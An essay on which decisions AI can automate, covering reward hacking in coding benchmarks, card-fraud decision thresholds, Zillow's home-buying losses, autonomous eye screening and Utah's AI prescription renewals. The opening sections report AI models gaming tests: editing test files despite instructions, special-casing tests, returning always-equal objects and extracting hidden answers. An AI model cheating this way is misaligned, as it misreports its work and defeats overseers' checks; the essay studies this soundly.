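Programmers usually check software with unit tests, which run a piece of code on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A function meant to add two numbers would pass the test "2 + 2 should give 4" even if it always returned 4. More tests make it harder for incorrect code to pass, but they can't cover every input. A model working on the code may also be able to edit the test files.

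METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published early figures on cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on the HCAST tasks and more than 43 times as often on the RE-Bench tasks. On one RE-Bench task it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder.

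Cheating is difficult to count, because a pass looks the same however the model got it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by creating tasks that no honest solution could pass. For example, a model might have to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of the tests requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. Models had instructions to follow the description over the tests, so any pass meant that the model had cheated.

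The researchers altered tests from two benchmarks, either by changing one expected result or by adding a test that contradicted another. LiveCodeBench contains short programming puzzles, while SWE-bench contains bugs from real projects with many files. Models could read and edit the tests, though the instructions forbade editing, and they had up to ten tries. With one expected result changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the result that test expected, or code that returned an object that counted as equal to anything.

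Simple changes made a big difference on the versions with contradictory tests:

| Change | GPT-5's cheating rate | o3's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions (LiveCodeBench) | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% |
| An option to stop and call for a person (SWE-bench) | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% |

The stricter instructions told the model to stop and explain any faulty test. The option to call for a person had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for every model, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks, where test results are useful feedback. Instructions can also fail completely. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a case where the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt told the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

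The problem continued into 2026. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested frontier models on several kinds of task and found that all of them exploited flaws in the specification, Grok 4 the most and Claude models the least. Reinforcement learning for reasoning increased the rate of exploitation by 32% or more. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model cheated so much that METR's measurement of its ability depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

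More recent models may cheat much less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The rates from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model cheats, but they do show that a model can pass a test without doing the work.

### Whether an exact checker prevents reward hacking

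Some surveys of verifiable rewards claim that a deterministic checker, which always gives the same work the same score, removes reward hacking. This is partly right, because a model can't persuade a program that compares two numbers to give it a better score, as it might persuade a human judge or a model trained to imitate one.

Models cheated on the tests in *ImpossibleBench* even though the tests were deterministic. Verma, who works only with verifiable rewards, had a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Countdown-Code* gives a model a mathematical problem and access to the program that tests its answer, then records separately whether the test passed and whether the mathematics was right. When the test passes but the mathematics is wrong, the model has hacked the reward, and this can happen however consistent the test is.

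Adding more tests doesn't necessarily expose a model's cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared ways of detecting cheating in programming tasks and found that tests hidden from the model improved detection only minimally, while a language model judge was very effective in clear cases. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, and a test checks only the part of that intent that someone wrote into it.

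Lean resists reward hacking better than software tests do because the goal is a valid proof of the right statement, and the checker tests for exactly that. The people who certified the Riemann proof also made sure the prover could not tamper with the checking. They took the statement from a separate file and ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, which could not run malicious code. Software teams can protect their tests in a similar way by making them read-only. But they can seldom test for everything they want, because a complete specification of what a program should do is often as hard to write as the program.

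### Whether ease of checking predicts what AI will automate

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and called this the "verifier's law". Wei starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, so a machine can make a huge number of attempts and keep what works. Later that year Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument, writing that traditional software automates what people can specify, while AI automates what they can verify. Practice works best if the machine can start again after each attempt, try many times efficiently and get an automatic score.

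Being able to check the result by computer loosens the requirement for a fully specified goal. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but people could say exactly what would count as a proof. AI's most striking results in 2026 came in mathematics and programming, which fits the argument well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test".

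One objection is that a computer can't check most of the work people value. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Nobody can repeat the same wedding to test different seating plans, and the couple may disagree about what makes a plan good.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts the objection into mathematics. Each task has a reliability ceiling

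*R** = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the right output and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much of it the prompt removes. Suppose the uncertainty is 10 bits, equivalent to ten yes-or-no questions with evenly balanced answers. If the prompt settles 6 of them, the ceiling is 0.6. If documents or a follow-up question could settle 3 more, the ceiling can rise to 0.9. The last bit depends on taste, and no amount of information will settle it. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if the prompt settles everything, as in a formal proof, and ideally verifiable if extra information could, as in many medical diagnoses. Creative writing is unverifiable.

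The ceiling limits how reliably a model can produce one target output, but people don't always need a specific output. A reader can love a poem that matches no target. Majumdar explains why no program could score poems in a way everyone would accept, but a machine might still write good ones.

Developers are also trying to build rewards for work that has no exact checker. One approach has another model grade each answer against a written list of requirements, which helps when experts can agree on the list. An older approach learns the reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the standard model that Liu and colleagues describe, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the answers' hidden scores. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 means about 73%. Training finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices,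 then uses them as the reward. It usually adds a penalty when the trained model moves too far from the original, because a model trained on an imperfect reward will learn to exploit its flaws.

MIRI recounts a failure at OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, which picked up the habit too. Yet AI has also progressed on work that has no exact checker. Liu and colleagues note that rewards learned from people's choices played a central role in developing InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Such rewards suit qualities like tone and politeness, for which it is hard to write down a single correct answer. Ease of checking may therefore be a better guide to which work AI masters first than to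 which work it will never do.

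## Card payments, where the cost of each error is set in advance

When someone pays by card, the bank that issued the card has a fraction of a second to approve or refuse the payment. No program can verify that decision at the time, in the way that Lean can verify a proof. If the payment was fraudulent, the bank may find out only weeks later, when the cardholder disputes it. The bank can still automate the decision because its staff can work out in advance what each kind of mistake costs.

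### How the costs of errors set the cut-off

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, use card fraud to explain their model of decisions. They start from the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to take the action with the highest expected payoff:

max over *x* of ∫ *u*(*x*, θ) d*F*(θ | *s*)

- *x* is an action, here approving or refusing the payment.
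- θ is the true situation, which the bank doesn't know.
- *u*(*x*, θ) is the payoff of taking that action in that situation.
- *s* is a signal, such as a fraud score, and *F*(θ | *s*) gives the probabilities of the situations once the bank has seen it.

The integral is an average of the payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. A payment is either good or fraudulent, so if *p* is the chance of fraud, the average payoff for each action is (1 − *p*) times its payoff for a good payment plus *p* times its payoff for a fraudulent one.

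Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can work out the payoffs of a decision, and that doing so takes time and effort, whereas economists usually treat payoffs as known. If a bank knew for certain whether a payment was fraudulent, it would only need to know which action was better. When it is uncertain, it also needs to know how much it loses by refusing a good customer and how much it loses by approving a fraud.

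Suppose the bank gains *g* = 2 from a good sale, loses *c* = 8 when it refuses a good customer, and loses *L* = 100 when it approves a fraud:

| | Good payment | Fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | +2 | −100 |
| **Refuse** | −8 | 0 |

Approving is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average, and refusing is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*. The bank should approve when

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* > −(1 − *p*)*c*

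Moving the terms around gives (1 − *p*)(*g* + *c*) > *pL*, and therefore

*p* < (*g* + *c*) / (*g* + *c* + *L*)

With these numbers, the cut-off is a fraud risk of 10/110, or 9.1%. At that risk, there are ten good payments for every fraudulent one. Refusing all eleven costs the bank 10 for each good payment (the 2 it would have gained and the 8 it loses by annoying the customer), or 100 in total, which equals the 100 it saves on the fraud.

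If a manager decides that refusing a good customer costs nothing beyond the lost sale, then *c* = 0 and the cut-off falls to 2/102, or 2.0%. A payment with a predicted 5% chance of fraud would go through under the old costs but be refused under the new ones, even though the prediction is the same.

The costs can also vary with the size of the payment. If the bank gains 2% of each good sale and loses the full amount of each fraud, while refusing a legitimate payment still costs 8, the cut-off is about 45% for a purchase of 10 and 2.7% for a purchase of 1,000. A single cut-off for all payments would therefore be too strict for small purchases or too lax for large ones.

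Setting the costs in advance makes automation possible, but *c* is harder to estimate than these sums suggest. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, calls it highly unrealistic to assume that organisations know their payoffs, and asks what a mistaken refusal or approval costs a bank in the long term. A customer whose card is refused in a restaurant might forget about it by morning or might use another bank's card for years. If the true cost is 20 rather than 8, the right cut-off is 18%, and the bank loses money on average by refusing payments with a risk between 9.1% and 18%. Its fraud figures would still look excellent, because they don't include the business lost through mistaken refusals.

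### Which cases go to a person

Agrawal and colleagues also consider decisions with many possible situations. In their simplified version, a safe action always yields *S*, while a risky action yields *R* in some situations and *r* in others, with *R* > *S* > *r*. Before anyone works out the payoffs in a particular situation, the probability that the risky action is better there is *v*. Someone who works them out can choose the better action, for an average payoff of *vR* + (1 − *v*)*S*.

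They then speculate about how people and machines might divide the work if the situations are numbered from the most common to the rarest:

- In situations 1 to *k*, people have enough experience to know the best action, so they can program a machine to take it.
- In situations *k* + 1 to *m*, the machine can recognise what is happening, but a person must work out what to do.
- In situations *m* + 1 to *N*, the machine cannot tell one situation from another, so it takes the safe action.

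If μᵢ is the probability of situation *i*, the expected payoff is

*V* = Σ₁ᵏ μᵢ[*vR* + (1 − *v*)*S*] + λ Σₖ₊₁ᵐ μᵢ[*vR* + (1 − *v*)*S*] + Σₘ₊₁ᴺ μᵢ*S*

λ measures the quality of human judgment. It falls below 1 because thinking takes time, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) explain in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, an earlier version of the same work. If a person has a 50% chance of working out the answer in each period, and each period of delay cuts the value of the result by a ninth, then λ = 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 8/9) = 0.9.

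Take *R* = 10, *S* = 6 and *v* = 0.5, with *r* at most 2 so that the safe action is the sensible default. Knowing the best action is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. If 70% of cases are common, 20% need a person and 10% are unreadable, the total is

0.7 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.6 + 1.44 + 0.6 = 7.64

Always taking the safe action would give only 6. Sending every readable case to a person would give 7.08, because common cases would wait for an answer people already had.

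Asking a person is worthwhile only if λ × 8 is more than 6, so λ must exceed 0.75. A shop can hold back a television paid for by card for an hour while somebody looks at the order, but a customer at a supermarket till won't wait that long. When judgment is too slow to be useful, the cases that would have gone to a person also get the default, so the decision is fully automated.

A better prediction machine can create more work for people, at least at first. If it learns to recognise half of the unreadable cases, people's share rises from 20% to 25% and the total payoff rises to 7.70. Once people have handled enough of these cases to know the best action in each, somebody can program the machine to take it. The payoff would then be 7.90, with only the remaining 5% left to the default.

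Agrawal and colleagues argue that the rarest and most complex cases may be more suitable for automation, because if nobody can tell which situation they are in, the best anyone can do is follow a default, which a machine can do as well as a person. They are replying to economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who expect people to keep their advantage in complex tasks.

The argument is sound if a safe default exists and the machine can identify when to use it, which KataGo could not do. Card payments have no perfectly safe action, because refusing a payment costs 8 if the customer is good and nothing if the customer is a thief. Asking for a code from the cardholder's phone comes closer, because most genuine customers can supply one and most thieves can't. The argument also depends on a person being unable to learn more about an unreadable case than the machine can, but a clerk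 can often find out whether a payment is genuine by phoning the cardholder.

People may also automate decisions that they could have improved. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) describes a person whose judgment gets worse as they monitor more kinds of decision. Such a person does best to monitor only the decisions where their judgment adds most and leave the rest to the machine, including some that they would have made better with enough attention. A bank can therefore have good reason to automate a decision even if it doesn't believe the machine is better at it.

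### Nine thousand payments a second

Attention is scarce in card payments. Visa processed 72 billion transactions in its fiscal third quarter, or about 9,000 a second, according to its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That was 10% more than a year earlier. Spending one minute on each transaction would take about 1.6 million people working eight hours every day.

Visa makes the prediction and leaves the decision to the cardholder's bank. Visa says its software evaluates up to 400 attributes of a payment and produces a risk score. According to an older Visa release, this takes about one millisecond. The bank then approves the payment, declines it or marks it for follow-up with the cardholder.

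Online shops often have a fraud system of their own. Stripe's *How we built it* describes Radar, the payment company's system, as of about 2023. Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in less than 100 milliseconds, then lets it through, blocks it or sends it for extra security checks. It blocks 0.1% of good payments.

Radar wrongly blocks about 0.1% of good payments, but fraud is about as rare, at roughly one payment in 1,000. Among a million payments, about 1,000 are fraudulent and 999,000 are good, and Radar blocks about 999 of the good ones. So even if it caught every fraud, around half of the payments it blocked would be from honest customers. That may still be the right policy, since the bank in the earlier example, with a cut-off of 9.1%, would accept up to ten wrongful refusals for each fraud it stopped.

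### Learning from payments that never happened

Building a fraud system requires knowing which past payments were fraudulent, but this information arrives late. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, an older talk about Stripe's methods, Manapat explains that a cardholder may take two months to notice and dispute a charge. Engineers building a model at the end of December would therefore leave out the last two months of payments, training it on those from January to September and testing it on those from October.

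Blocked payments are a bigger problem, because nobody finds out whether they were fraudulent. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes they can record only when a case is decided one way. In Manapat's account, a model trained a year after the first one did much worse, despite using the same method and the same amount of data. The first model had been blocking suspicious payments all year, so the second had few examples of the fraud it most needed to recognise. Manapat says that fraudsters also adapt, but that this did not explain such a large drop.

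Stripe's remedy was to let some suspicious payments through on purpose. Manapat gives an example with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, the model scores 100,000 as risky enough to block, but the system approves a random 5% of them. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each approved payment stands for 20 that the model flagged, so the model must have flagged about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds had low scores and went through. The model therefore catches about 80,000 out of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. When engineers train the next model, they count each of the 5,000 payments 20 times to make up for those the system blocked.

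A refined version approves more payments just above the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and hardly any with the highest scores. The resulting fraud is the cost of this information, and Manapat imagines a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for it. Card companies have plentiful data partly because they can afford to buy it through such experiments, each of which costs little.

### Fraudsters who respond to the system

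An engineer who trains a fraud detector on past payments assumes that future payments will resemble them. Prat points out that the people making the payments have their own goals and will change their behaviour in response to the detector. The bank's choice of detector therefore helps cause the distribution shift that later makes the detector less effective. No records can show how criminals will react to a detector that nobody has used yet.

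Stripe's fraud detection system, Radar, at first dealt mainly with purchases on stolen cards, but criminals also took up card testing, in which they make many small payments to find out which stolen cards still work. A newer model, trained on tens of billions of transactions, raised the share of these attacks that Stripe caught on its largest users from 59% to 97%, with no rise in false refusals, according to WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman*. The engineers could respond because the attacks left patterns in the data.

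Other frauds leave much less of a pattern. PYMNTS's *Scams Capture 22.4% of Fraud Dollars as Banks Adjust Defenses* (2026) attributes 22.4% of the money lost to fraud to scams, and recommends that banks look harder at payments that arrive with a valid login or the customer's approval. If a caller persuades a man to send his savings to a fake investment fund, the bank can confirm his identity and still miss the fraud. It must also decide how far to obstruct a payment that its customer wants to make, and better prediction won't settle this because the answer depends on the payoffs.

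Sometimes the customer is the fraudster. Adams (2026) reports in *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found* that the payment processor Adyen sees payment crime falling overall but shifting towards abuse by consumers, which is harder to spot. False claims made up 4.5% of fraud losses in a survey covered by PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), about double their share a year earlier. If a customer buys a television, keeps it and denies having ordered it, the bank or the shop may lose the money, and the next model may learn from a genuine payment labelled as fraud.

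Legitimate buying patterns also change. *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how Visa is preparing banks and shops for purchases by AI agents. An agent might compare forty shops at three in the morning and buy from one its owner has never heard of. A model trained on human shoppers could easily misclassify this as fraud.

Card payments therefore meet the data condition only temporarily, and companies have to retrain their models to keep meeting it. Decisions can stay automated during the lapses because most errors are small, which favours automation on Dhar's map, and because people can often correct them. For example, a customer can try another card, and a bank can reverse a disputed charge.

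### Zillow's bets on house prices

Zillow, an American property website, seemed to have similar advantages when it started buying houses in 2018. Its Zillow Offers business made owners cash offers, did light repairs and resold the houses. Its goal, profit, was easy to measure, and Zillow had years of price data and a well-known program for valuing houses, the Zestimate. From February 2021, the Zestimate served as the initial cash offer for some houses. People still inspected houses and helped price them, so this was not strictly full automation, but the plan depended on software that could price houses reliably at scale.

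In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It stopped making new offers in October, blaming a backlog of repairs. In November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down the value of its houses by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on them in the following quarter. That business lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

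Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company expected. Zillow had to predict what a house would sell for several months later, after buying and repairing it. In the autumn of 2021 prices were still rising, but more slowly than before, and Zillow had paid too much for thousands of houses.

Delay alone can't explain the difference from card payments, where it can also take two months to learn whether a decision was right. Zillow's bets were much larger, and its errors tended to go in the same direction. Suppose a company owns 10,000 houses worth $350,000 each, and its valuations are typically off by 5%. If the errors are independent, they nearly cancel out, leaving a typical error of 5% / √10,000, or 0.05%, on the total value. But if the entire market ends up 3% below the forecast, the company loses 3% on every house, or $105 million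 in total, and would lose more if it owned more houses.

Another explanation is that owners know things about their houses that are missing from a program's data. Two houses may look identical in the data even though one is worth $310,000 and the other, which has a damp cellar, is worth $290,000. An offer of $300,000 for each is right on average, but the owner of the dry house is more likely to refuse, so the company tends to end up with the damp one. Even plentiful records of ordinary sales can therefore misrepresent the houses that a company will get to buy.

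In a third account, managers were more to blame than the software. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that Zillow had been trying to catch up with a larger rival, Opendoor, and had raised its offers to win more houses, even though some of its own staff worried about overpaying. If so, the company was pursuing growth as well as profit, and it set its prices to meet a goal other than the one it had stated.

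Opendoor's record gives this account some support. It bought more houses than Zillow in the same quarter without a comparable write-down, so Zillow's own choices probably made its losses worse. But Opendoor lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, after interest rates rose and the housing market cooled, so a company could evidently avoid Zillow's 2021 mistakes and still lose heavily in a market-wide downturn.

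## Eye screening and prescription renewals without a doctor

A bank can usually reverse a mistaken decision about a card payment, but some medical mistakes are permanent. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the photographs of the eye. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

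### Reducing an eye examination to one question

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Treatment works best when it starts early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

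An eye doctor can look for anything wrong and choose among many responses, but IDx-DR only determines whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Specialists already had a numbered scale for the disease, on which level 10 is none, 20 is mild, 35 to 47 is moderate, and 53 or above is severe. "More than mild" means level 35 or higher, or swelling in the central part of the retina, in at least one eye. The American Academy of Ophthalmology already advised people below that line to come back in a year and people above it to have a specialist's evaluation. Each result therefore leads to one action, so this is the kind of diagnosis Goldfarb and Lindsay thought a developer could automate.

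The FDA also limited its authorisation to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with blurred vision or other persistent symptoms.

A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks that they are sharp, well exposed and show the right part of the retina. Separate detectors then look for signs of the disease, such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and another algorithm combines their results into a yes or a no. The developers trained the detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Before the trial, they fixed the cut-off between yes and no, balancing missed cases against needless referrals.

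To measure IDx-DR's accuracy, the trial compared its result for each patient with the majority grade of three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin, who did not know its results. The readers had better evidence than IDx-DR because they graded a second set of images, which certified photographers took in stereo and which covered more than twice as much of the retina.

### The trial in American clinics

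Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people in 2017. The staff who operated IDx-DR had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. If the system rejected their photographs, they could try twice more, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try another three times.

IDx-DR gave a result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 patients with a complete grading from Wisconsin. It caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. To get more cases, the researchers had begun seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar partway through the trial. After correcting for this statistically, Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the system catches) of 87.2% and a specificity (the share of other patients that it clears) of 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the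 researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand.

Among the patients recruited in the ordinary way, 97 of 500, or 19%, had more than mild disease. At that rate, the trial's figures mean roughly the following for 1,000 patients:

| Result from IDx-DR | More than mild disease | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| See an eye doctor | 162 | 72 | 234 |
| Come back in a year | 24 | 703 | 727 |
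| No result | 12 | 27 | 39 |

If the clinic also refers the 39 people without a result, 273 see an eye doctor and 727 do not. The 72 needless referrals take up patients' time and worry them, but a specialist will examine those patients before treating anyone. The 24 missed patients are the bigger concern, though most of them probably have disease near the dividing line, because the system caught everyone at level 43 or above in the trial. They should have another chance of detection a year later.

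The value of automated screening also depends on how many cases would be found without it. About 198 of these 1,000 people have the disease. If only half of them see an eye doctor, even a perfect doctor will find only 99, while IDx-DR finds 162. This comparison assumes that everyone sits for the photographs and that the people IDx-DR refers go to an eye doctor. Eye doctors also miss cases, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies that measured their sensitivity, on the same scale, at 33%, 34% and 73%. The company behind IDx-DR paid for the trial, though an outside firm locked the system and kept the results from the company until the end.

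Because IDx-DR has a narrow objective, it can miss other eye problems. Eleven patients in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. These were not errors by the stated objective, but a patient who hears that the eye test was clear may well skip the full examination that would have found the problem.

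### A German hospital with one attempt and no eye drops

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tried the system on 875 inpatients at a specialist diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not get a full set of images from 92 of them (10.5%). The system could not analyse the photographs of another 228 (26.1%), and it graded the remaining 555 (63.4%). That percentage is far below the American figure of 96.1%.

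But the two studies gave their staff different rules. The German examiners used no eye drops, because widening the pupils can bring on an acute form of glaucoma. A study that Hunfeld and colleagues cite found this in only two of 6,760 people. The examiners were also not allowed to retake photographs that the system had rejected, since the study was meant to resemble a busy clinic. In the American trial, the system accepted the first set of photographs for 64.7% of patients, a set taken after one or two retakes for 11.7%, and a set taken after eye drops for the other 23.6%. So the first attempt succeeded about as often in both countries, and retakes and drops probably explain most of the gap.

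The patients differed too. About half of the Germans had type 1 diabetes, compared with 7% of the Americans. The Germans were aged 8 to 92, and the hospital did not turn anyone away for already having eye disease.

Accuracy is harder to compare. In Germany the system assigned one of four grades: none, mild, moderate or severe. Hunfeld and colleagues compared its grade with an eye doctor's examination of the same patient through widened pupils. The two matched for 54.2% of the patients the system graded. The system overestimated the severity in 41.0% and underestimated it in 4.8%.

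Grading a patient with healthy eyes as having mild disease counts as an error here. In the American trial it would have counted as a success, because people with mild disease and people with none get the same advice. Even specialists often disagree about the line between mild and moderate disease. The German reference was also weaker because it rested on one doctor's opinion of each patient.

These differences don't explain why the system grades too high so much more often than too low. Hunfeld and colleagues conclude that a physician should continue to supervise it. Grading too high is the safer error in screening, and only two patients with severe disease received a lower grade. In 23 of the 26 underestimates, a doctor grading the same photographs also went lower than the full examination, so the damage may have been outside the photographs.

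### What refusing to grade achieves

Most of the German refusals seem to have been right. Of all the available images, only 5.1% were ones that the system rejected as unanalysable but eye doctors could read, and 2.8% were ones that it accepted but the doctors rejected. KataGo, by contrast, estimated a high chance of winning until just before it lost. IDx-DR can more easily detect when to refuse, because blur and darkness are visible in the photograph and a separate algorithm checks for them. That algorithm would not help with a sharp photograph of a disease that was new to the detectors.

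Patients with unanalysable photographs were older, with an average age of 61, compared with 46 for those the system graded. It could grade only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres. Cataracts, which cloud the lens, caused many rejections. Staff failed to get a full set of images from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. The patients who could not be graded therefore include many of the people who most need an examination. Refusing to grade protects them if the clinic sends them to an eye doctor, but it does as much harm as a false all-clear if a receptionist says that the test didn't work and nobody follows up.

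Refusals also make the system less useful. If the German hospital referred everyone without a grade and everyone graded moderate or severe to an eye doctor, it would refer 472 of the 875 patients, or 54%, so the machine would save 46% of the examinations. In the table for the American clinics, it saves 73%. The difference is partly because hospital patients are sicker. Even 46% would help in Karlsburg, where the hospital has an eye doctor only one day a week.

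Better photography would help more than a better diagnostic algorithm. Whether IDx-DR receives images like those it learned from depends a good deal on who takes them. One nurse in the study failed to get images from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%. The share of a medical student's photographs that could not be analysed fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a 196-day break.

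### Utah's AI for renewing prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) says renewals make up roughly 80% of medication activity. According to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

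The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription. A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the photograph against data from Surescripts, a network that records which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. A chatbot then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses. If everything fits the medical guidelines, the system sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, the case goes to a physician. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose.

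The contract lists 192 drugs, including pills for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives, asthma inhalers, blood thinners and vitamins. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

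The same memorandum casts doubt on that last exclusion. It proposes that patients on three blood thinners should have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. It also contains a request for Doctronic to drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch but evidently missed some drugs whose renewal is less routine than it looks. The pilot's supervisors found them while a physician was still approving each renewal.

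The system's data have gaps too. Surescripts shows that a pharmacy supplied a drug, but not the patient's blood pressure, kidney function or recent hospital notes, and patients can't always supply this information when the chatbot asks. A woman who has taken the same tablet for six years may not know that her kidneys now clear it more slowly. The memorandum acknowledges that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

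The office argues that doctors often lack this information too. Physicians covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of each one, and Utah pharmacists can already supply a 30-day emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so requiring a full medical record would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring them to.

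### How the state planned to hand over the decision

Utah planned to withdraw the physicians in three stages. The signed contract and later accounts from the company describe them differently:

| Stage | Signed contract | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they go out | A physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each drug class |
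| 2 | A physician reviews renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards | Physicians check a 10% sample |
| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% each month | Physicians check random samples |

Fortune (2026) reported that the figure of 250 applies to each category of medicine. The contract lists its drugs under nine headings. If those are the categories, physicians would approve 2,250 renewals in the first stage instead of a few hundred.

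Neither number can rule out rare errors. If 1.2% of the system's renewals were dangerous, a physician who checked 250 renewals would still have about a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, 1,250 clean cases would rule out only rates above about 0.24%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At a rate of 0.24%, 20,000 renewals would include 48 dangerous ones. Checking a sample afterwards will reveal a common fault fairly quickly, but a 10% sample will miss nine out of ten individual errors.

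The contract names several measures of performance, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no figure that Doctronic must reach before moving on. IDx-DR, by contrast, had to meet targets that its developers could not adjust after seeing the results. Doctronic's evidence from before the launch also came from urgent care, where a patient might have a new sore throat, rather than from renewing prescriptions for people who have taken a medicine for years. In 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's main diagnosis matched the physicians' in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%.

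The pilot used its fallback from the beginning. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter requested a renewal that would normally have been eligible, but the system rejected it and connected the reporter to a doctor by video. These consultations are free for rejected patients, so a rejection delays them but doesn't necessarily leave them without their medicine.

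Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* tells patients that a physician doesn't have to approve each renewal. That was the plan, but seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first stage, with doctors approving every renewal. The contract ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. The pilot's results so far are therefore evidence about an AI that recommends renewals while a doctor makes the final decision.

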